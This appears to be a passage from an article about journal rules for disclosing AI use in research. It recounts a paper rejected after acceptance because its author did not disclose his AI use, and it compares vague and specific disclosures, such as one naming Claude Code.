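A journal can reject a paper if its author breaks the disclosure rule, even after accepting it. Sokol describes a 20-year-old in Chennai who said he had built a system that conceived, carried out and wrote a study of a distant radio source. By his account, a journal of the American Astronomical Society accepted the paper in March 2026, then rejected it because he had not disclosed the nature of his AI use.

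Under these rules, scientists who delegate an analysis are as responsible for every number as if they had calculated it themselves, and they must tell readers that an AI was involved. The rules don't establish how much checking is enough, and readers can't tell from the author list whether a scientist read every line of the code or only saw it run.

A specific disclosure can help readers tell the difference. O'Brien and colleagues state that they chose the tests and chart types for their own statistics and used Claude Code to help implement them. That is more useful than just the name of a tool, because readers can see who made the main statistical choices. To judge the scripts, readers would also need to know how someone checked them.
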